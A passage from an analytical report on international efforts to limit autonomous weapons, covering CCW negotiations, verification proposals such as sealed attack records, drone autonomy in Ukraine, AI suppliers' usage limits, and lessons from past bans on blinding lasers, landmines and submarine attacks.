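A negotiating mandate would have put more pressure on the opponents, but Russia or the United States could still have vetoed the finished treaty, and either can do so in 2028. The group is due to report in the last full year of Donald Trump's term, so the American position may not have changed by then. Supporters did gain a commitment to write a text, which could be useful if they later take it elsewhere.

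### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument against a new treaty is that existing law already controls what matters. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. They must do so whether they use a rifle, a bomb or a computer. A commander who sends a radar-hunting munition over a busy airport may be breaking these rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish limits where, when and how states may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify banning present or near-future ones outright.

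Russia made a similar argument in September 2026, telling the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, which is at least possible. A drone does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire while it gathers more information. A country without accurate autonomous weapons might use artillery instead and kill more civilians. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods.

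Leaving that choice to each state is the weakest part of the argument, because governments disagree about what the law requires. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that attackers must verify the specific object they are about to hit. For example, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets must still check that the sensor has found a launcher and not a civilian van. If this is right, existing law may already forbid some uses of weapons that choose their own targets. But a government could answer that its software does the verifying, and the general rules do not clearly settle whether that is enough. Austria warned that such differences would produce many national interpretations and weaken the law.

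General rules also make violations hard to recognise. An outsider cannot judge whether civilian harm was excessive without knowing what the commander expected to gain. Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to recognise, although someone would still have to show that software chose the target. States have added specific bans to the general law before, including one on blinding lasers in 1995.

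Responsibility is another gap. If software attacks a school that nobody meant to attack, prosecutors may struggle to prove that the commander intended the crime or knew it would happen. The December draft states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and requires states to ensure individual accountability. It does not specify whether the commander, the operator or the official who approved the weapon is responsible for a mistake.

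The case for new law is strongest for weapons that target people, because a soldier becomes illegal to attack the moment he raises his hands in surrender. It is much weaker for weapons that attack missiles or warships far from civilians. A ban limited to weapons that target people would let states keep many of the autonomous weapons they already own. But it would also forbid drones that could find and attack infantry despite heavy jamming, which an army at war might badly want.

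### Routes around the consensus rule

A majority in the UN General Assembly can act without the agreement of every military power. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The next one, in 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to consultations in New York. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how the discussion expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. That December, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against that resolution after voting for the first two.

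These resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly can also start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. China joined in 2020. The Assembly also voted to start negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

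Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. States that want strict rules could then write them without giving Russia or the United States a veto. They could restore the ICRC's two additions, for example, and hope that the treaty eventually makes autonomous weapons less acceptable everywhere. Austria and New Zealand called for a new treaty after the 2021 conference failed, and campaigners suggested a separate process. Regional groups in Latin America and Africa have since issued joint calls for regulation, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

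The drawback of moving the talks to another forum is that the countries most likely to build these weapons could stay out. Russia says that moving them would be counterproductive, though it has an interest in keeping them in the CCW, where it can block decisions. But Britain also considers the CCW uniquely suited to the work, partly because it brings military and legal experts together. The new mandate makes it harder to move the talks before 2028, because moderate governments can say that the group deserves time to finish.

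### Voluntary principles

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It covers military AI in general, not only weapons. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to check that weapons are legal, test systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They do not promise to give up any weapon. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration.

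The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in the same month. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported its call to action. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced a more detailed document, which the United States supported and China did not. Experts advising REAIM then recommended creating a permanent dialogue on military AI and barring AI from authorising nuclear strikes, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

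At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment. The United States and China did not sign, BTW Media reports. In 2025, the United States had also opposed a broad UN resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to Klare.

These decisions cast doubt on the American position in Geneva. The United States said in November that it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but nine months earlier it had refused to sign voluntary norms. It may have objected to the wording or the forum, since it wrote the voluntary 2023 declaration. But it did so under Joe Biden, and CIGI notes that Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 security strategy. The United States might therefore not support even a non-binding text in 2028.

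Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance in A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one that does. Binding rules would not remove that fear unless governments could tell whether their rivals were following them.

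## How a limit on autonomous weapons could be checked

Drones raise the same problem as missiles with targeting software. The same drone may wait for an operator's command or attack by itself, depending on software that a technician can change after the inspectors leave. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that the change could be as simple as throwing a switch.

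### What drones in Ukraine do without an operator

A common form of autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which a drone flies the last kilometre or two to a marked target by itself, even if jamming cuts its radio link. According to the website Trench Art, small quadcopters gained this ability on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front followed in 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls it "task-level autonomy", as distinct from a fully independent killer robot.

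The distinction is already becoming less clear. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, one Ukrainian tells Martyshchenko that the software can spot a target a kilometre away and put a box around it before the pilot has seen anything. If the pilot then accepts the box, it is debatable whether the pilot or the software selected the target.

The best figure for the scale of use concerns the Hornet, an American drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them in about three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source, and "AI targeting" could mean that an operator picked the target and the drone only followed it. But the military publisher Janes lists the Hornet as able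 to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. Whether a Hornet counts as an autonomous weapon in the treaty sense could therefore depend on whether an operator picks the target on that flight, even if the drones themselves are identical.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software for recognising targets and steering towards them that developers can fit to many kinds of drone. An arms agreement therefore could not simply list the aircraft that have this ability. The cheapest version of one such module costs $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). The head of Ukraine's military AI centre says that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems are in use at the front and that over 200 Ukrainian companies are developing AI-enabled drones. Russia has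 put target recognition on new versions of its Geran and Molniya strike drones.

Claims that drones have killed people on their own are harder to confirm. *Без оператора і без зв'язку* (Shpodareva, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told *New Scientist* this may have happened in a trial in about 2024. In Libya in 2020, drones attacked fighters retreating from Tripoli. A UN panel described the drones as programmed to strike without a data link and named the Turkish Kargu-2, whose manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve each attack. The Kargu-2 can probably operate with or without that approval, so identifying the model does not show whether an operator approved the attacks.

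### A sealed record of each decision

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to prove that the weapon could not attack by itself. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target and give every order to fire, with a narrow exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells. A state would keep evidence of each order to show that it had complied.

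The state would keep the full record of an attack in a "black box" at the control station. A "glass box", whose hardware and software anyone could study, would hold only a hash of the record, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file from the code. A state could therefore commit to one version of an attack at the time, and disclose that version only once it had lost its military value. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

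Suppose that a drone armed with a missile finds a truck near a bridge:

1. The operator and the commander insert physical keys that carry their identity codes. The weapon doesn't work without the keys.
2. At 14:03:10 the operator marks the truck, and at 14:03:22 orders the drone to fire. The black box saves the video the operator saw, the commands, and a second video of the operator's hands and screen.
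3. The glass box at the control station stores a hash of that record, with the time of the order.
4. At 14:03:23 the glass box on the drone registers the launch. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. It also receives and stores the code from the control station, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Some weeks later, inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes from both boxes.
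6. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of this attack. It computes the hash again, and a match proves that the state has handed over the file it sealed at 14:03.

The organisation would check some attacks at random and others because something looked wrong. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) gives two examples of suspicious signs: reactions too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

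Until the final step, the state would disclose only codes and times. The times would show how often it attacks and at what hours, so Gubrud and Altmann are not quite right to say that a thief who stole the whole database would get nothing but gibberish. Because the final step would reveal much more, including how good the drone's camera is, Altmann would let months pass first, though probably not much more than a year.

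Random checks could catch widespread cheating without examining many attacks. If a fraction *f* of the recorded attacks had no real human decision behind them, and examiners checked *n* records, the chance of finding at least one would be about:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of 10,000 attacks were violations, examiners who checked 300 records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 10 percent were violations, 30 records would be enough. These figures assume that examiners recognise every false record they see. If they recognised only one in five, they would need to check about 1,500 records to have the same chance at the 1 percent rate.

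### How a state could still cheat

A hash proves that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that the record was true to begin with. A state could let the software choose a target, show an operator a staged video, and seal the operator's response. The forgery would have to match the drone's sealed data, what witnesses saw and what satellites recorded, so a state could probably forge the records of a few attacks but not of thousands.

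A state could cheat more easily by having real operators approve the software's targets within seconds, because every record would then be authentic. Examiners could see how quickly the operators had acted, but the treaty would have to specify how much thought was enough. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a commander to have enough information to judge each target without relying on machine recognition. Few armed forces that use AI would accept that standard. In 2024, Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had spent about 20 seconds each on some of the people in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as targets.

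A state could also build drones without glass boxes and keep them for a war. Their attacks would never enter the database, so random checks could not find them. An enemy that recovered one of these drones would have good evidence of a violation, but only after the state had used it.

This approach works least well for drones that destroy themselves when they hit, which includes most of those discussed above. Altmann suggests that such a drone could send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station would then seal both records. Jamming can block that transmission, and it is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. Treating a missing record as a violation would let an enemy create violations by jamming, while excusing it would let violators blame jamming. Investigators could still compare the last target the operator had marked with the place where the drone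 came down, which would expose a drone that had switched to a different target.

Altmann accepts that the scheme needs development and testing, and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat. He expects the extra cost to be negligible. It would be for a large aircraft with missiles, but a pair of secure recorders could easily cost more than a $150 autonomy module.

### Limits on features that inspectors can see

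Banning all armed drones would be the simplest limit to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and weapon mounts under the wings. Even this limit would work only for larger aircraft. CSIS points out that soldiers can turn an ordinary quadcopter into a bomber, or a drone that crashes into its target, by attaching an improvised explosive. About 40 countries had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann doubts that any will soon give them up.

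Size and range are also visible, at least roughly. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remote-controlled weapons, as European countries did for tanks under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A cap on range would limit how far from the front a malfunctioning drone could kill people. But it would have to cover every drone of that range, including those with an operator in full control, because they look the same as autonomous ones. Ukraine is unlikely to give up the Hornet's 200-kilometre range to restrict what the drone's software may do.

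A numerical limit could be based on how many drones an army has for each control station. If an army could launch a thousand drones at once but had only fifty operators, they could not steer each drone in such a launch. A high ratio would only hint at autonomous weapons, because the same operators could fly the thousand drones one after another, and many long-range drones just follow a programmed route to a fixed target.

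Gubrud and Altmann wanted an absolute ban on autonomous attacks on people, but inspecting the aircraft would reveal less about compliance with such a ban. Warheads that scatter fragments are suited to killing infantry, but they are also effective against trucks and radars. The most direct evidence would be the list of objects that the software recognises. Finding "person" on that list would still be ambiguous, because a drone must be able to recognise people to avoid them.

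### Weapons reviews and tests of behaviour

Many states must already review the legality of new weapons under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Defence ministries carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish the results, so other countries learn very little from them. Frequent software updates make the reviews even less reliable. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a further review after a "substantial" change to a system but doesn't define the word, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out. Such systems need constant updating, according to the head of Ukraine's AI centre, so the software in use may differ from the version reviewed a few months earlier.

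Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate weapons by how they behave, not by whether they are "autonomous". They set two criteria, and a system that met both would need stricter oversight:

- It depends on machine learning in a way that brings particular risks, such as mistaking targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, or to advice on them, whether or not a person supervises.

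These criteria would cover Russia's Lancet, which reportedly uses AI to find its targets, but not the older Harpy, because its simple tracking is predictable. They would also cover software that only advises commanders. Verification would be considerably easier because nobody would need to establish whether an operator was in control during a particular attack.

States would then agree on tests. For example, a model trained on pictures of vehicles in forests might have to show that it can still identify vehicles in a desert. Each government would run the tests with its own staff and would not have to disclose how its weapons worked. A voluntary consortium would update the standards and could coordinate audits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer this to a treaty because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules.

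Armed forces have their own reasons to want such tests. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the $150 module, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks, and not all of the AI targeting systems that manufacturers rushed to the front have proved effective. But an army mostly wants to know whether a drone hits tanks, and may care less about how often it mistakes an ambulance for one. Rivals would also have to trust the army's results, and trust that it had tested the same version of the weapon that it used. Tests of behaviour could make autonomous weapons more reliable, but they would do little to reassure a country that feared its rival had removed people from the decision.

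### Investigating wreckage

A state can examine an enemy drone that falls on its territory without asking anyone's permission. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators compared the wreckage with that from other attacks and told *The New York Times* that they could prove Russia was letting AI choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the three as the first civilians known to have died in this way.

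Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators could still read the code a Molniya drone used to recognise objects. The drone carried an unencrypted Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia.

Most discussions of verification assume that nobody could learn this much, and Ukraine did so without revealing any secrets of its own. But Russia may well encrypt the next drone, which it would want to do anyway to stop Ukraine from learning how to deceive its sensors. To show whether the drone had used its code, investigators would also need its flight path or a log of commands, which may not survive a crash. The investigators also worked for one side in a war. Other countries would be more convinced by a treaty organisation that could examine the same wreckage, although it might not reach the site for weeks.

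### The case that no limit can be verified

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". It still recommended looking for ways to verify future agreements. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the case for the commission's conclusion.

A drone that can only follow a marked vehicle needs the same camera and computer, and much the same software, as one that can choose its own targets. The difference may be a single setting. If a treaty allowed drones to follow marked vehicles, developers could openly work on them for years and end up with nearly everything they need for drones that choose their own targets.

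Gubrud and Altmann expected a violator's preparations to be detectable because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they argued that national intelligence should reveal any banned activity large enough to threaten a country's security. But in Ukraine both armies test new targeting software in combat, where a test looks like any other attack. Altmann also argued in 2024 that a ban would affect armed forces little because they did not yet depend on autonomous weapons. He warned that this might change within a few years, and it may already have changed, since thousands of Hornets now fly each month.

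Another weakness is that the sealed records might not prove a violation until a year after the battle it helped to win. The other side could then stop complying too, but that threat hardly matters to a government that expects to lose the war.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly obey some weapons bans that have no checks, such as the ban on bullets that expand in the body. The comparison is weak because expanding bullets would give an army little advantage, while drones that keep working when jammed can cut off its enemy's supplies.

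Sceptics of verification are right about any rule on what a drone is able to do, but less clearly right about a rule on how armed forces use drones in large numbers. A state could hide a few autonomous attacks almost indefinitely, but ten thousand would leave wreckage all over enemy territory, and thousands of soldiers and programmers would know about them. That evidence could show that the state made such attacks routinely, though it would rarely prove who or what had chosen a particular target.

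### Restrictions by suppliers

The companies that supply AI can sometimes see how an army uses it, which foreign inspectors can't. In 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to enforce its own limits on how the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, used its Claude models. In negotiations over the terms of use, the department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

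Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued on 27 February, it said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It added that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any mission. The day before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the company had offered to help make such weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

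Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later said the cause was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

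Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, the appeals court ruled two to one for the department. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably succeed.

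The majority's reasoning shows the basic problem with relying on suppliers. A company can enforce a limit only if it can interfere with its product, and an army has good reason not to want a supplier with that ability.

OpenAI immediately took Anthropic's place, reaching its own agreement with the department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

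OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. They run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff, and the company says this lets it independently verify that the department respects its limits. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so running only in the cloud is an obstacle to one kind of autonomous weapon. It does less to stop a model from choosing targets before the drones take off. OpenAI would depend on its software and staff to detect that use, and could then end the contract, but other governments might not hear about it.

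Drones don't need the most advanced AI models. The Hornet's manufacturer wrote its own targeting software. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't sell the Molniya's computer in Russia, but that buyers there can get one through resale markets. Suppliers can probably do most to restrict the large systems that plan campaigns and recommend targets, because armies have few alternatives to them.

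### The four questions

How a limit could be checked depends on whether it concerns the human decision, the people under attack or the aircraft. In each case the temptation to cheat is strong. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that weapons that need no operator resist jamming and help armies that are short of soldiers, and that losing them hardly matters if they are cheap. Altmann considers speed the strongest motive, because between equal opponents a delay of seconds can decide which side loses its weapons.

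| | A human order for every attack | No autonomous attacks on people | Caps on size, range or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Clear that someone must give an order; unclear how much thought it requires | Fairly clear for soldiers on foot; less so for people in or near vehicles | Clear |
| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Missing or hasty records, and wreckage that shows what a drone could do | Casualties, and sometimes software that treats people as targets | Visible for large aircraft; very little for small drones |
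| **What do checks reveal?** | The times of attacks at first, and months later what operators saw | The same, plus what the software recognises and how to deceive it | How many drones a state has and where it keeps them |
| **What does a cheater gain?** | Faster attacks that continue despite jamming, with fewer operators | The ability to hunt infantry despite jamming | Longer reach or bigger attacks, depending on how far it exceeds the cap |

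## Past bans on blinding lasers, landmines and submarine attacks

States sometimes obey weapons bans even when nobody inspects for compliance. Armies have gone without blinding lasers since a 1995 ban, and most countries have given up antipersonnel landmines. But in the Second World War, the main naval powers broke a rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, even though everyone could see the violations. In all three cases, how much states needed the weapon mattered more than the risk of detection.

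### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew that a fairly weak beam could destroy a soldier's eyesight from far away. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. Neil Renic writes for the ICRC (2019) that other states dismissed such weapons as "science fiction".

In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two blinding lasers for sale. One was China's ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that could damage eyes two or three kilometres away. The United States was developing one that fitted on a rifle. According to an ICRC statement published by the Acronym Institute, blinding lasers were close to large-scale production.

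The United States at first opposed a ban. Michael Matheson, an American delegate, said in January 1995 that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit (quoted in Laser Focus World, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind campaigned against this position. Later that year, William Perry, the defence secretary, renounced lasers meant to blind, and the Pentagon cancelled its research programme shortly before the final talks. CCW members adopted the ban as a new protocol on 13 October (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

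The wording of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) dealt with Matheson's objection. The protocol forbids using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they also have other combat functions. A rangefinder is therefore legal even if it blinds someone by accident, though armies must take precautions against this. The ban covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. A laser built to disable gun sights and binoculars is legal, even if it blinds the soldier looking through them. So is a "dazzler", which blinds people temporarily. The protocol forbids states to transfer blinding lasers, but not to develop, build or store them.

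The ban on blinding lasers does not require inspections or declarations. Doctors can recognise laser injuries, but an injury does not show whether the laser was designed to blind. In 2018, the United States accused China of aiming a military laser at American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring the eyes of two airmen. China denied it. Even if the accusation was true, the laser could have been a legal dazzler.

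The ban has nevertheless held. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified the protocol, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a blinding laser in battle since 1995. China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 after producing about two dozen. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the ban's success to its narrow wording, which still lets armies dazzle enemy soldiers and gain much the same advantage. They admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. Governments also had a selfish reason to support the ban, since a rifle-sized laser would have been an excellent weapon for terrorists to use against airline pilots.

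### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The CCW has had rules on landmines since 1980. They required armies to keep mines away from towns unless there was a military target nearby or the minefield was marked. Scharre and Lamberth call these rules "a miserable failure" and say that by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries. When CCW members met in 1995 to strengthen the rules, only 14 states supported a ban, and because decisions required consensus, the members agreed to only modest changes.

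Canada then started separate negotiations. In October 1996, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished landmine treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

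The treaty forbids members "under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same words. Mines set off by vehicles remain legal, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tries to remove them. Scharre and Lamberth admire this drafting because the rule sounds absolute while the definition contains the compromises.

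Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They report their progress every year. The treaty has no standing inspectors, but campaigners compare the reports with evidence from the field and publish what they find. By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and only Greece and Ukraine had failed to finish destroying their stocks, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, Global Rift reports.

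It can be difficult to determine who laid new mines. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, of laying mines that had injured Thai soldiers along their border. Cambodia replied that the mines were left over from its civil war.

The treaty also influenced some states that did not join. In 2014, the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump dropped this policy in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. But in late 2024 Biden twice agreed to send mines to Ukraine, although the United States had had a moratorium on exporting them since 1992 and Ukraine belonged to the treaty. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The stigma against mines seems to have restrained non-members mainly when they had little need for them.

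### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Five European members have left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states left in December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

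All five border Russia, which never joined. Mines can slow an invading army and force it onto routes the defender has prepared for, and a small country can afford many of them. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed far less likely.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful and accuses Ukraine of grave breaches for using mines.

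The treaty still has 162 members, and the states that left will have to replace the mines they gave up. Finland had destroyed about a million. The withdrawals were public, so Russia learned of them months in advance. Members that wanted mines again left openly instead of cheating, perhaps because they want Russia to know that the border will be mined. Mines and other leftover explosives still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Global Rift adds that at least 84 percent were civilians.

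### The 1936 rule on submarine attacks

The London protocol of 1936 allowed submarines but restricted how they could attack merchant ships, repeating a rule from a 1930 naval treaty. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed it, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, and Germany joined the same month. In all, 53 states became parties, as lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) shows.

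The rule clearly prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Violations were easy to recognise because survivors could describe the attack and the ship's radio operator could report it as it happened.

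A submarine that obeyed the rule gave up its main advantage, concealment, because it had to surface, order the ship to stop and wait while the crew got off. It had no room to take them aboard. According to a 1932 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the average submarine was also too slow and too lightly armed to stop many merchant ships from escaping. A merchant ship could ram a submarine on the surface, and a single shell could leave it unable to dive.

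Early in the First World War, German submarines warned merchant ships and let their crews leave before attacking. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. By 1917, Germany was sinking ships around Britain without warning.

The same thing happened faster in the next war. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered submarines to follow the rules. That evening a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people, apparently because its commander mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility, and its navy later falsified the submarine's log. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann propose for autonomous weapons would make such forgery harder.

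Britain had also made it more dangerous for submarines to follow the protocol. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* describes a 1938 British handbook that told merchant captains to report submarines by radio, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning could expect warships or aircraft to arrive. Within weeks of the war starting in 1939, Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, although its navy's lawyers had recognised that this would violate the protocol.

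In September 1942, a German submarine sank the British liner *Laconia* off West Africa, then surfaced and began rescuing survivors. An American bomber attacked it while it was displaying a red cross and towing lifeboats. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, responded by forbidding rescues. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that he had violated the 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had done much the same.

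### Scharre's explanation of successful bans

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None*, he argues that a ban's success depends on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries must cooperate, according to Defense.info. Scharre and Lamberth add several conditions, including a clear line between what is and isn't legal. They regard military usefulness as the most important factor in whether states want a ban.

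This explanation fits blinding lasers well, but its factors are so flexible and the cases so few that it could fit almost any outcome. Blinding lasers seemed horrible, armies had alternatives, few countries could make them, and the forbidden purpose was reasonably clear. But it is easy to call a weapon marginal after states have given it up. The Pentagon thought blinding lasers useful enough to fund, and nobody knows how useful they would have become. How horrible a weapon seems is as hard to measure as how useful it is.

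The landmine treaty is a better test, because Scharre and Lamberth wrote about it before the withdrawals. In 2022, they noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked in 2014 of leaving the treaty, and suggested that countries near Russia might come to regret giving up mines. In 2025, five of those countries gave notice. Mines had become more useful to countries that feared an invasion, though they were as horrible as before and their definition had not changed.

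The treaty also suggests that which countries join matters more than how many. It worked for decades without the three largest military powers because most members had no enemy likely to invade them. But Russia's absence mattered more to Finland than the membership of 162 other countries.

The 1936 submarine rule is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that clear lines make bans succeed. Naval officers understood the rule but broke it because obeying it could get their crews killed. Scharre and Lamberth think a total ban on submarines might have worked better because it would have been simpler. They also list the ability to comply as a separate condition for success, and the difficulty of complying explains the failure better than a lack of clarity does.

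A total ban on submarines would have solved that problem, but countries that could not match the British fleet would probably have rejected it, because submarines were most valuable to them. Britain, which had one of the two largest surface fleets and depended on merchant ships for its food, proposed a ban at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused.

### What autonomous weapons have in common with each

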